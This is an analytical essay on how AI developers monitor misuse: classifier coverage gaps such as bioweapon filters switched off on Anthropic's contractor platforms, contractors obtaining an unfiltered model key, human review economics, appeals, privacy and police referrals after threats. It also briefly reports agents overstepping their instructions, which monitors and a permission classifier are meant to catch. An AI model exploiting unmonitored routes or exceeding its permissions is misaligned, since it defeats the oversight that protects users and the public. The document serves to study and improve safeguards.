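The two positions are mostly compatible, because the February statement was about weapons and self-assessment covers every kind of harm in the company's usage policy. A flag on a fraud operation is easy to act on because the operation continues for weeks, evidence builds up, and closing the account does some good even after a thousand messages. A flag on one conversation about virology is much harder to use, because real weapons projects are so rare that nearly all such flags are mistakes, reviewers can seldom tell from the text who is asking, and if the answer was dangerous, the user already has it.

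Self-assessment might also address part of the February objection. A reviewer can use a priority score and a one-sentence reason to decide where to start, which isn't possible with a flag alone. But the 78% and 94% figures combine all kinds of harm and measure agreement between models, so they don't show whether flags about weapons have become more useful.

The company's real-time filters weren't running on some of its traffic, which gave it another reason to want offline checks for weapons. In February, it apparently didn't know about this gap.

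### Eleven months without blocking or logging

Developers pay contractors to converse with their models and rate the answers, then use the results in training. Anthropic first deployed models with blocking classifiers for biological weapons in May 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports, citing the company's August 2026 Risk Report, that those classifiers didn't block anything on its contractor platforms until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access in that time and generated about 133 million exchanges.

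The cause was a single setting, intended only for internal use, that turned off both blocking and logging. If a classifier flagged an exchange, the system neither blocked it nor recorded the flag, and no reviewer learned of it.

Anthropic says that many of the outside vendors that had vetted the contractors couldn't have screened out even relatively unsophisticated attackers. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Anthropic also says that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, for instance as a red-teamer.

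Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent during the period for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

| Origin of the flagged transcripts | Number | Read by staff, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None mentioned |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | All 62 |

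Staff read 92 transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations were on potentially dual-use topics. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

That conclusion is probably right, but staff read only 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts, where real misuse would be easy to hide. Red-teamers are supposed to ask for dangerous things, and Anthropic named their role as a way in for an attacker. If 5% of the transcripts (about 19) had been genuine attempts at misuse, a random sample of 30 would have contained none of them about one time in five. Even a reader who came across one might not have recognized it, because a genuine attempt can look identical to a conscientious test.

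The scan may also have missed things. It covered what people wrote but not the models' answers, and Claude Sonnet 5, like any classifier, produces some false negatives.

### Misses that no classifier score shows

Developers measure a classifier's detection rate on material that they feed into it, so the measurement can't reveal traffic that never reaches the classifier or flags that go nowhere. For a deployed system,

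share of harm stopped = share of harmful traffic covered × detection rate × share of flags that lead to a stop

Suppose a classifier detects 95% of the harmful exchanges it scans, but 10% of all harmful traffic comes through a platform where a setting disables it. The system then stops at most 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of harmful traffic. Improving the classifier to 99% would raise that to 89.1%, while correcting the setting would raise it to 95%. If attackers learned of the unscanned platform and moved there, the share of harmful traffic scanned would fall toward zero, but the published detection rate would still be 95%.

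A platform with no recorded flags may have no misuse, or it may be failing to record flags. One way to check is to send known harmful test messages down every route that real traffic takes and confirm that each one is blocked and logged. Separate switches for blocking and logging would also have helped, because offline monitoring is supposed to catch what blocking misses, and it can't if one mistake disables both.

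According to The Next Web, finding this gap made Anthropic think it more likely that it has other gaps it doesn't know about. The company hadn't considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk in its February report. It now says it should have rated the risk from its models at that time as low rather than very low.

A second failure on the same platforms came to light in April 2026 through a tip from someone outside Anthropic. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models and used the models for things outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, this route gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, with no blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the route had already been open for several weeks.

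### Stored data and its limits

Anthropic could investigate the gap only because it still had the raw transcripts. Users' conversations often aren't kept that long. The blogger thezvi notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that anyone who uses Fable 5 has to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. If a 30-day limit had applied to the contractor platforms, about ten of the eleven months would have been impossible to check by the time anyone looked.

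Business Today reports that Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for investigation, and that self-assessment collects no additional data. Keeping flagged conversations longer is a sensible compromise, but it helps only with conversations that were flagged at the time. If a developer deletes June's unflagged conversations in July, it can't search them for a new kind of misuse it discovers in October.

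Many businesses won't accept even 30 days of retention, because their prompts contain client files, details of unreleased products or medical records. Some have zero data retention agreements, under which the developer doesn't keep prompts and answers after processing them. Real-time filters still work under these agreements, since they need the text only while the model is writing. The slower kinds of offline monitoring don't work, because they compare conversations from different days and the earlier ones are no longer stored.

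Anthropic's proposed solution is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) covered the announcement in September. A public beta for eligible customers opened on November 23.

In the system Abdullahi describes, prompts and answers go into cloud storage that the customer controls and encrypts with its own keys, and Anthropic promptly deletes its temporary copies. Automated monitoring looks for patterns across many requests. When it finds something suspicious, it opens a "Safety Case," which lists the kind of harm and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts. The customer's security team reads those transcripts and reports back. Anthropic receives information about the flags, but its staff can't read the conversations.

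For many threats, the customer is a better reviewer than Anthropic. If an outsider has stolen an employee's login, or an AI agent has started copying files it shouldn't touch, the customer has good reason to act. It also knows what it has authorized. Snowflake's reviewers could clear 561 of their 610 flagged sessions because they had the original requests and evidence of who had permission to do what, while a reviewer at Anthropic would usually have neither.

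The arrangement works badly when the customer is responsible for the misuse. Anthropic traced those 100,000 incidents of child sexual abuse misuse to one customer, and a customer like that would be unlikely to report itself. Restricting the beta to eligible customers should keep out many such customers, but not a dishonest employee on the security team of an eligible bank. Anthropic would still see how many flags each customer had and in which categories, so it would notice a customer that had thousands of serious flags and a reassuring explanation for each. It could then suspend the account or demand an explanation, but it couldn't check the explanation against the conversations.

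## When a case goes to a human reviewer

Referral gives a developer a third option besides letting an exchange pass or stopping it. The cost comparison behind the 0.1% threshold works with three options too. As before, a wrongful stop costs 1 and a miss costs 1,000. Suppose that a review costs 0.2, mostly in staff time, and that the reviewer is always right. If p is the probability that the exchange is harmful, the expected costs are

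pass: 1,000 × p

stop: 1 − p

refer: 0.2

Passing is better than a review when p is below 0.02%, and stopping is better than a review when p is above 80%. Everything in between should go to the reviewer. The toxicology student's question about which poisons a routine hospital test would miss had a 0.5% chance of coming from someone who means harm. The system stopped the answer when it could only pass or stop. With review as a third option, a person looks at the case, and the 199 out of 200 askers who are harmless get an answer.

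Referral is worthwhile only if a review costs less than about 1. At a probability of 0.1%, passing and stopping both have an expected cost of about 1, and at any other probability one of them has a lower expected cost.

C. K. Chow worked out the general form of this rule for pattern recognition in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). A machine that reads printed characters, for example, can decline to name a smudged one. Chow gave this "reject option" a fixed penalty but did not specify what happens to the rejected item. Mozannar and Sontag also accounted for the expert's mistakes in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020). They used examples of the expert's decisions to train a classifier together with its rule for handing cases over, so that the system learns to defer when the expert is more likely than the classifier to be right. A filter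 trained this way might send a doubtful question about enzymes to a biologist but classify a doubtful piece of code itself.

### Reviewers who make mistakes or take hours

Suppose the reviewer clears a share m of the harmful exchanges and wrongly stops a share f of the harmless ones. Referral then costs

0.2 + p × m × 1,000 + (1 − p) × f

A delay adds to this. If a harmless user's answer arrives hours late and is worth half as much, we count a loss of 0.5. All the error rates and delays below are invented.

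| Reviewer | Refer when the probability of harm is between |
|---|---|
| Always right, no delay | 0.02% and 80% |
| Clears 1% of harmful exchanges, stops 5% of harmless ones | 0.025% and 6.8% |
| Clears 10% of harmful exchanges, stops 5% of harmless ones | 0.028% and 0.74% |
| Always right, but the delay costs a harmless user 0.5 | 0.07% and 60% |
| Clears 10%, stops 5%, and the delay costs 0.5 | 0.08% and 0.27% |

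The upper limit drops sharply because missing a harmful exchange counts 1,000 times as much as stopping a harmless one. Stopping an exchange that has a 50% chance of being harmful has an expected loss of 0.5. Sending it to a reviewer who clears one harmful exchange in ten has an expected loss of about 50, since 0.5 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 50. A developer who accepts the ratio of 1,000 shouldn't let a fallible person release such an answer. The calculation is a little unfair to reviewers because it uses one error rate for all cases, and they presumably make fewer mistakes on blatant cases than on subtle ones.

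When reviewers are scarce, the developer also has to decide which cases they see first. A perfect reviewer reduces the expected loss most at a probability of 0.1%, where a review with a loss of 0.2 replaces an automatic decision with a loss of about 1. At 50%, the reduction is only 0.3, and at 90% the loss from a review is greater than the loss from stopping the answer. Reviewers whose job is to release answers should therefore start with the most doubtful cases. Companies start with the worst cases, which makes sense because their reviewers mostly decide what to do about an account.

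### Why people rarely clear a live answer

An assistant can write a short answer in four seconds, and a five-minute review takes 75 times as long, even if a reviewer is free. The developer could hold the answer until the review is done, but most users would give up waiting, which has much the same effect as blocking the answer. The developer could instead release the answer and review it afterward, but that would be too late to prevent any harm the answer could do on its own.

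OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that a company building a product on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each of its users. If OpenAI detects malicious use by one of them, it may withhold the model's answers to that person until its automated monitoring system has confirmed that they contain nothing harmful. It may also review the person and reject all their future requests.

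Decisions about accounts suit human reviewers much better. Evidence builds up over days, a few hours' delay matters less, and closing an account prevents harm that hasn't happened yet. In cybersecurity especially, a single exchange often provides too little evidence to judge. OpenAI assesses the risk from Astra at the level of whole operations because a user can combine individually permissible steps from several sessions, accounts and products into an attack.

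OpenAI has also given its reviewers the harder job of finding harmful uses that automated detection misses. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) quotes the company as needing "near perfection," with human monitors finding such uses quickly. Reviewers who see only what the filters flag can't do this, so they also need cases from other sources, such as slower offline scans or reports from the public. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes combining the company's own detection systems with reports from users.

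People do intervene live when OpenAI runs Astra internally with tools. A monitor checks for signs that the model is exceeding its instructions and pages people who can stop the work. An agent may run for hours, so someone who responds after five minutes can still prevent a lot of damage.

### Approval by the user

Agent products also rely on users to approve what the agent is about to do. If OpenAI's monitor pauses one of Astra's tasks, users of ChatGPT or the programming tool Codex may have to review the action before the agent continues. When Astra runs through the developer interface, where nobody may be watching, OpenAI stops the task instead.

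The user often knows better than any reviewer whether an action is right. For example, only the user can say whether the agent was supposed to delete last year's invoices. Asking the user to approve actions therefore protects people from the agent, but it doesn't protect anyone from the user, because someone who wants malware will approve every step.

Developers have published a few error rates. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that an early web-browsing agent asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have, over 607 test tasks. That figure doesn't measure whether the user then made a good decision. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of the company's programming tool approved 93% of permission requests. They may have read each request and found most harmless, or they may have clicked "yes" without reading. Anthropic was worried about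 the second possibility and built a classifier to take over many of the decisions. The classifier missed 17% of the actions in which the agent had really overstepped, although the sample contained only 52 such actions.

### Four companies' procedures

Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, has the procedure closest to Chow's rule. Classifiers rate the severity of harmful content, and a separate system scores each customer's pattern of use. Frequent, severe or apparently intentional abuse, such as repeated jailbreak attempts, raises the score. By default, a language model may then review a sample of the flagged material. A person can take over if the automated review doesn't meet a confidence threshold in a complex case or isn't available.

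According to OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), when a filter blocks a biology answer, the block triggers an automated review and, if needed, a human one. Reviewers can find a violation or a risk of violence, dismiss or deprioritize the case, or pass it on for a more detailed human review, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026).

Anthropic's Safeguards team designs the detection systems and enforces the rules. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) focuses on the results and gives counts of bans and appeals.

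Google's procedures differ by product. *Abuse monitoring* covers the Gemini API, through which programmers use Google's models. Google may manually review a project that consistently shows suspicious activity. *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* covers Google Cloud customers. It allows Google to log a customer's prompts and have employees read them if a classifier detects something that needs investigation.

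| | Microsoft (Azure OpenAI) | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (Gemini API) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Harmful content or a pattern of abuse that automated review can't settle | A flagged account or conversation, including blocked biology answers | The company's own detection systems, or a report | Consistently suspicious activity in a project |
| **What the reviewer sees** | Flagged prompts and answers, retrieved by request number | The flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and behavior over time | Flagged conversations; self-assessment adds a priority and a one-sentence reason | Flagged prompts and answers, from data kept for 55 days |
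| **Reviewer** | Authorized employees following set guidelines | Trained reviewers, with biothreat experts for biology | The Safeguards team | Authorized employees following set guidelines |
| **Possible actions** | Email, then suspension or termination | Dismissal, further review, or a ban that can extend to the user's other accounts | Warning, suspension or termination | Email, usage limits, suspension, or closure as a last resort |
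| **Appeal** | Usually a chance to explain or fix the problem first, except in severe or repeated cases | Yes, with a second review | Yes, by a form that requires logging in to the banned account | Yes, by a link in the notice |

OpenAI can also restrict an account that it considers a higher cyber risk without banning it. Astra then refuses a broader range of security requests, and OpenAI's monitors take in more context. This is useful when a reviewer can't tell a penetration tester from an attacker, because the account stays open for everything else.

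Of these four companies, only OpenAI says its reviewers include subject experts, and the experts it mentions are in biology. General moderators following guidelines can recognize a threat or a fake dating profile, but few could tell a vaccine protocol from preparations for something harmful, or a legitimate search for software flaws from an attack. A moderator who can't tell can either accept the machine's flag, in which case the review adds nothing, or pass the case to somebody who knows the subject.

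Microsoft asks customers for an explanation before suspending them, probably because its customers here are businesses. A customer may run a chatbot that thousands of strangers use, and can fix the problem by removing one user.

### How many reviewers it would take

The invented assistant with 100 million exchanges a day produced about a million flags a day at a false-positive rate of 1%. At five minutes a case, reading them all would take 83,000 hours a day, or about 10,400 people working eight-hour shifts. The better filter's 51,000 flags would need about 530 people a day. If reviews run every day and each person works five days a week, the total staff would be about 14,600 for the first filter or 740 for the better one, before allowing for holidays or sick leave.

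Five minutes is also a low estimate for a serious case. It may be enough to read one exchange, but not to go through a month of an account's conversations.

Automatic pre-review can greatly reduce the number of flags people have to read. The better filter raised 50,940 flags a day, of which 940 were correct. Suppose a language model rechecks them all, keeps 90% of the correct flags and discards 95% of the false ones. That leaves 846 correct flags and 2,500 false ones, which 35 people could read in a day. Precision rises from 1.8% to about 25%, but the model also discards 94 harmful cases that no person will see.

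Even the 3,346 remaining cases may be more than a company can handle. A team of ten would get through 960 of them, or 29%, and the rest would pile up. The order of review then matters a great deal, since reviewers need to see a plan to hurt somebody this evening before several hundred phishing emails. Microsoft's pattern scores and the priorities Claude assigns in its self-assessments both help set that order, although a serious case with a low score may never reach a reviewer.

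Anthropic reported banning 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, or about 63,000 a day. Reading each case for five minutes would have taken about 660 people every day. The total was almost eight times the 1.45 million bans reported for the previous six months, and a review team could hardly have grown that fast. Software probably closed most of these accounts without anyone reading a conversation. Some bans wouldn't have required reading one, because Anthropic also closes accounts opened from places it doesn't serve.

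### How reliable reviewers are

Experts disagree fairly often. For its October 2025 work on mental health, OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists judge more than 1,800 responses to people in serious difficulty. They agreed on whether a response was desirable in 71% to 77% of cases. If each case has one right answer, and every clinician has the same chance a of finding it independently of the others, two of them agree with probability

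a² + (1 − a)²

Agreement of 74% then corresponds to each clinician being right about 85% of the time. This is a rough guide at best, since many of these cases may have no single right answer. The clinicians were also judging what the assistant wrote, and it could well be harder to judge from a few messages whether a stranger is in danger.

Even higher accuracy than that isn't enough when most flags are false. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of harmful cases and wrongly confirm 5% of harmless ones, the same error rates as the automatic pre-review. If they read all 50,940 flags, they would confirm 846 correct ones and 2,500 false ones, and about three quarters of the resulting bans would be mistakes. If they read only the flags that the pre-review passed on, and their mistakes were independent of the pre-review's, they would confirm 761 correct flags and 125 false ones, and about 14% of the bans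 would be mistakes.

People who can see a machine's verdict tend to repeat its mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, and made some of the ratings wrong on purpose. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggested rating was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced group dropped from 82% to 46%.

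A moderator who opens a case marked "high priority: weapons" is in a similar position. If the label raised the share of false flags that reviewers confirm from 5% to 30%, and the share of correct flags they confirm from 90% to 95%, there would be 750 wrongful bans and 804 justified ones. Nearly half the bans would be wrong, even though a person had approved every one. A developer can test whether the label affects decisions by hiding it in some cases and comparing the results.

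A long run of false flags can instead lead reviewers to dismiss real cases. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. A reviewer who has dismissed fifty false flags in a row may well dismiss a real one next, and tiredness probably makes this worse. Airport security services counter the problem by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans at random. A developer could insert known harmful conversations into the review queue, which would also measure each reviewer's miss rate. Both studies used images, so the exact percentages won't carry over to text.

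### Harm to reviewers

Reading disturbing material can harm reviewers' mental health. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the work had given them post-traumatic stress and other conditions. AI companies have had the same problem with text. Perrigo's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour to Make ChatGPT Less Toxic*, published by TIME in 2023, describes contractors who labelled passages about child abuse, murder and suicide so that OpenAI could train a filter. All four workers he interviewed said the job had left them mentally scarred.

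Pre-review exposes far fewer people to harmful cases, but each of them sees many more. In the example, 530 people reading every flag would each see about two harmful cases a day, while the 35 people reading what the pre-review leaves would each see about 24. Severity ranking adds to the strain, because reviewers see the most upsetting cases first and may never reach the dull ones. A company that saves hundreds of salaries through pre-review could reasonably spend some of the money on shorter shifts, rotation and counseling. Rotation would probably improve accuracy as well.

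### Appeals

Appeals let the developer recheck the cases most likely to be mistakes, since people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. Reviewing them also takes few staff. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, about 2,200 a day, which 23 people could read at five minutes per appeal.

The company overturned 42,000 bans, which was 10.6% of the appeals and equal to 0.37% of the number of accounts it banned in the same period. Neither percentage is the share of bans that were wrong, because many people with a good case never appeal. They don't know they can, or they find it quicker to open another account. If those who didn't appeal had been right as often as those who did, about 1.2 million bans would have been mistakes. The true number is probably lower, because many of the banned accounts were presumably fraudulent. The range is still very wide,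 and only a fresh review of a random sample of bans would narrow it.

A banned user also needs a way to reach the people who decide. Anthropic lets users with banned personal accounts log in to appeal, and those banned for breaking its usage policy can still export their data. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* warns that repeated violations can lead to restrictions on a person's whole Google account, which for many people includes their email and photos. A month-long appeal is a much bigger problem for someone who has lost access to those than for someone who has lost only a chatbot.

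### The privacy objection

People tell AI assistants about their illnesses, marriages and debts, and few imagine a stranger reading it. This privacy objection to human review is strongest where flags are least accurate. If reviewers read all 50,940 flagged conversations in the example, they would read 50,000 harmless ones a day. People who suspect that strangers read their conversations may also stop asking about the things they most need help with, such as an abusive partner or suicidal thoughts.

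Companies reply that they limit reviewers' access. At Microsoft, reviewers can retrieve flagged requests only one at a time, by number, from secured computers and with a manager's approval for each access. For services in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are also located there. These measures are good protection against an employee looking up a neighbor out of curiosity, but they don't protect someone whose conversation the system wrongly flagged, because reviewers are supposed to read flagged conversations.

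Pre-review helps more, since it would cut the number of harmless conversations that people read from 50,000 to 2,500. A human reader is more intrusive than a program because a person can recognize a name, remember it or pass it on. A machine already has to read each message to answer it, so another program that discards the text afterward adds little to the intrusion, though some people object to machines reading their messages as well.

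The three-way rule should also count the intrusion as a loss. If this raises the loss from each review to 0.5, up from 0.2, a perfect reviewer should see only cases with a 0.05% to 50% probability of being violations. For minor violations, where a miss is perhaps twice as bad as a wrongful stop, the better of passing and stopping never has an expected loss above about 0.67, so a review at 0.5 is rarely worthwhile. An automatic warning is a better response to, for example, a request for a rude limerick about the user's boss.

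Another option is to have no human reviewers. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes its abuse detection as fully automated, with no human access to what customers send or receive. OpenAI does something similar for biology when a customer has a zero data retention agreement. It screens the answers without keeping them and can still act on what it finds. But nobody at the developer can then check an automated finding against the text before a customer loses access. Microsoft warns customers who opt out of human review that detection may be less accurate, and it may ask them to turn review back on to reduce the risk of a suspension.

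That choice seems fair, but only large customers, who can negotiate for privacy, get it. People with free accounts have to accept the standard terms. Microsoft restricts the opt-out to businesses that one of its account teams manages or that belong to an eligible program. Google Cloud exempts customers with a master agreement by default, even when they use the "Cyber Permissive" version of Gemini 4 Argon, its frontier model. Google stores up to 30 days of these customers' prompts and answers in the customer's own environment, and its staff may not read them. But when the same customers use Claude Fable or GPT Astra through Google, Google's employees may read flagged prompts unless the model's developer has approved an exemption. The risk is unlikely to depend so much on whose model it is.

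## Threats to life: when reviewers contact police, families or crisis services

A reviewer who reads "I'm going to kill him" may have to decide whether to send police to somebody's home, while a question about toxins only requires a decision about an answer or an account. A novelist, a man furious with his landlord and a man who bought a gun that morning could all type that sentence, so the reviewer has to judge whether it expresses an intention. If the reviewer is wrong, the police search can't be undone, whereas a company can reverse a wrongful ban on appeal.

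The cost comparison is also different, because police don't always prevent an attack they hear about. Let p be the probability that the user will attack, H the harm of an attack, e the chance that a report prevents it, and c the harm that a report does to someone harmless. Reporting is the better choice when

p × e × H > (1 − p) × c

Suppose an attack is 10,000 times as bad as an unnecessary police visit. If a report prevents one attack in ten, the reviewer should report when p is above about 0.1%. If a report prevents only one attack in a hundred, the threshold rises to about 1%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good figures for the real values. But the formula explains some of the disagreement below, since people who expect police to handle a vague tip well will want a much lower threshold than people who don't.

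### OpenAI's policy since August 2025

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes the company's policy as of that August. When its systems detect users who are planning to harm others, they send the conversations to a small team that is trained on the company's rules and can ban accounts. If the team finds an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, OpenAI "may refer it to law enforcement." At the time, the company did not refer self-harm cases to police, out of respect for users' privacy.

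OpenAI has changed this policy several times. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (September 2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an exception for teenagers. If a user under 18 has suicidal thoughts, OpenAI will try to contact the parents, or the authorities if it can't reach the parents and harm is imminent.

OpenAI also loosened its criteria for referring threats to others, as its vice president of global policy explained in a February 26 letter to the Canadian government (O'Leary, 2026). Because a user might never mention the target, means and timing of an attack, reviewers could now refer a case without these details. Mental health and behavioral experts had begun helping with difficult cases.

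In April 2026, OpenAI went from saying that it might notify police to saying that it does so when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others." The most worrying cases first go through a longer investigation, which uses structured criteria to rate the risk. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published in May, covers how the assistant notices and responds to risk that builds up over time, not when the company notifies police.

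### Tumbler Ridge

The February letter was a response to a mass shooting. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system had flagged a ChatGPT user who, over several days, described scenarios involving gun violence. According to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), about a dozen employees debated what to do. Mother Jones (2026) reports that company leaders decided the case did not meet the threshold of "credible and imminent" risk. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police.

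On February 10, 2026, the user, by then 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students, a member of staff and herself. Once her name was public, OpenAI discovered that she had opened a second account after the ban, which its system for catching repeat offenders had missed.

Altman apologized to the town in April. David Eby, then the province's premier, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

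OpenAI and the people suing it disagree about who made the decision in June 2025. Families of seven victims sued in April, and 30 more complaints followed on September 2. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, describes the new allegation that OpenAI's own investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but the team responsible for public relations and policy overruled them. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, called this false, saying that the investigators report to him and that public relations played no part.

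British Columbia filed its own suit in San Francisco on September 21. Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI* lists the claims as negligence, aiding and abetting a mass shooting, and liability for a defective product. The province wants compensation, including the cost of a new school, and a court order to prevent a repetition. Its attorney general said she chose California because that is where OpenAI decided not to report. OpenAI had already asked the court to dismiss the families' cases, arguing that they belong in British Columbia. Gulf News' *British Columbia sues OpenAI over Canada school shooting* points out that Canadian damages would probably be much smaller.

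Lee (2026) writes in *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part* that the province's legal theory is new and the obstacles are real. Politics may be another obstacle, since the government that filed the suit has lost an election. In CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’* (2026), the departing attorney general asks the incoming premier to confirm that he will continue the suit.

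### What OpenAI knew in June 2025

The reviewers had several days of violent scenarios from a user whom they considered dangerous enough to ban. They may also have had chats about attacking a famous shopping mall, which the user had discussed, according to a later Mother Jones report relayed in Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*. If that report is right, the chats named a target, although not the one she attacked, and it is harder to argue that they contained no planning. OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment on the report. It is also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to hand over documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026), so the public still can't compare the chats with the decision.

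The reviewers could not have known about the second account, the school or the date. The Republic mentions that the user had a history of mental health contacts with police, which the RCMP knew but the reviewers presumably didn't. If OpenAI had put the chance of an attack at 1 in 500, and what the police knew made an attack 20 times as likely, the chance would have been about 4% (both numbers are invented). Police can check their own records before sending officers to a house, which is a good reason to set a lower threshold for telling police than for sending officers.

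The attack came eight months after the ban, so the reviewers may have applied their rule correctly on any ordinary meaning of "imminent." If they did, the rule was at fault, because requiring imminence excludes anyone who plans slowly. OpenAI has since relaxed the evidence it needs, but its criteria still include the word "imminent."

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account if it discovered it today. That is weaker evidence of improvement than it sounds, because everybody at the company knew how the case ended. A fairer test would mix the June 2025 chats with those of similar users who never hurt anyone, and give them all to reviewers who don't know the outcomes. If the reviewers referred this account and only 2% of the others, the new criteria would be much better, but if they referred 60% of the others too, the main change would be that OpenAI refers more people.

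OpenAI may have the data to estimate how many other people the looser criteria affect. Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, reports that Canada's AI minister asked the company to reassess whether anything it had flagged in the past year should be referred to the RCMP. His office later confirmed that OpenAI had reviewed past cases. The number of extra referrals from that review would provide the estimate.

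O'Leary wrote that the work with experts had begun "several months ago," which would be well before the shooting. Global News asked for the exact date and got no answer. If the looser criteria were already in use by January, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had banned earlier and might have reported this one in time.

No one can know whether a report would have prevented the shooting. The province's complaint asserts that one telephone call could have. Bruno (2026), in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, warns against assuming that it certainly would have. Given what happened, even a 5% chance of prevention would have justified the call. But in June 2025 the reviewers would have had to multiply that 5% by the probability that this user would go on to attack, which is small because few people who write such things do. Lawyers for the families allege that OpenAI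 stayed silent because "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands." If the company did reason that way, it was putting its own convenience first, but it may have been right that it would have had to report thousands of cases.

### Referrals to police in 2026

Several chats reached the police in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office* covers the four American cases in the table, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Reportedly Alerted FBI* covers the Korean one.

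| Place and date of the chat | Threat | How police learned of it | Last reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, March (ChatGPT) | To kill an ex-girlfriend | OpenAI told the FBI | Guilty plea in August; eight years' probation |
| San Antonio, August 11 (Claude) | Questions about a shooting at a nearby elementary school | The FBI told local police | Arrest on a felony charge of making a terroristic threat |
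| San Francisco, August 14 (Claude) | Against Anthropic's chief executive; the user said he had bought a rifle | Anthropic told local police | No arrest or charge by September 4 |
| Lee County, Florida, September 26 (Claude) | To "shoot up" the sheriff's office; a mention of a new gun the next day | Anthropic told law enforcement | Felony charge; arraignment set for November 2 |
| Namyangju, South Korea, November 24 (Claude) | To blow up Anthropic's headquarters | Anthropic told the FBI, which told Korean police | Search on December 2 found nothing; police still considering a charge |

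It isn't clear who told the FBI about the San Antonio chat, so Anthropic may not have referred the case.

Whether any of these referrals was a false positive depends on the definition. The term could mean that the person never intended violence, that the evidence fell short of the company's own criteria, or that the words weren't a crime.

The Korean case comes closest to being a false positive in the most important sense, that there was no danger. The man told police he had been swearing at the AI as a joke because he disliked its answers, and the officers concluded that he posed no threat. But he had named a target and a method, so a reviewer following sensible written criteria might well refer the same message again. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Shares Claude User's Messages and Data With FBI* (2026) notes that the reports don't establish whether Anthropic sent the earlier conversation along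 with the threats. That context could have helped the police judge whether he was planning a bombing or was just angry at the AI.

In Lee County, the woman told deputies that she used Claude as a diary. According to Business Today, the Florida law covers written threats to kill or to carry out a mass shooting, made in a way that lets another person view them. A conviction would establish that she wrote such a threat, but not that she was going to attack anyone. Oddly, if she showed the entry to nobody, others could view it mainly because Anthropic's reviewers can read flagged chats.

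The guilty plea in the ChatGPT case is the firmest outcome on the list, and the reported charges include the same Florida offense. The plea supports OpenAI's judgment that the threat was worth reporting, but it doesn't show what the man would have done without the report. The San Antonio arrest is weaker evidence because it shows only that police took the questions seriously.

The San Francisco man may have been dangerous even though he wasn't arrested. Police could check whether he had really bought a rifle. If he hadn't, the referral looks more like a false alarm, but if he had, most people would probably want the police to know, even if he had committed no crime. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Narc'd To The FBI* (2026), citing the San Francisco Standard, puts Anthropic's report to police four days after the chat. August 14 was a Friday, so a weekend may explain part of the delay, but four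 days is a long time if the company believed he had a rifle and was about to use it.

If an officer's visit persuades someone to give up a plan to hurt people, the record can look the same as it would after a false alarm: the search found nothing and nobody was hurt. Outcomes alone therefore can't show what share of these referrals were justified. To estimate that, independent experts would have to read what the reviewers read and judge whether it justified a report.

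There is also no total count of such cases. These five are known because reporters found them, and Anthropic's published report on government requests doesn't include referrals the company makes on its own initiative.

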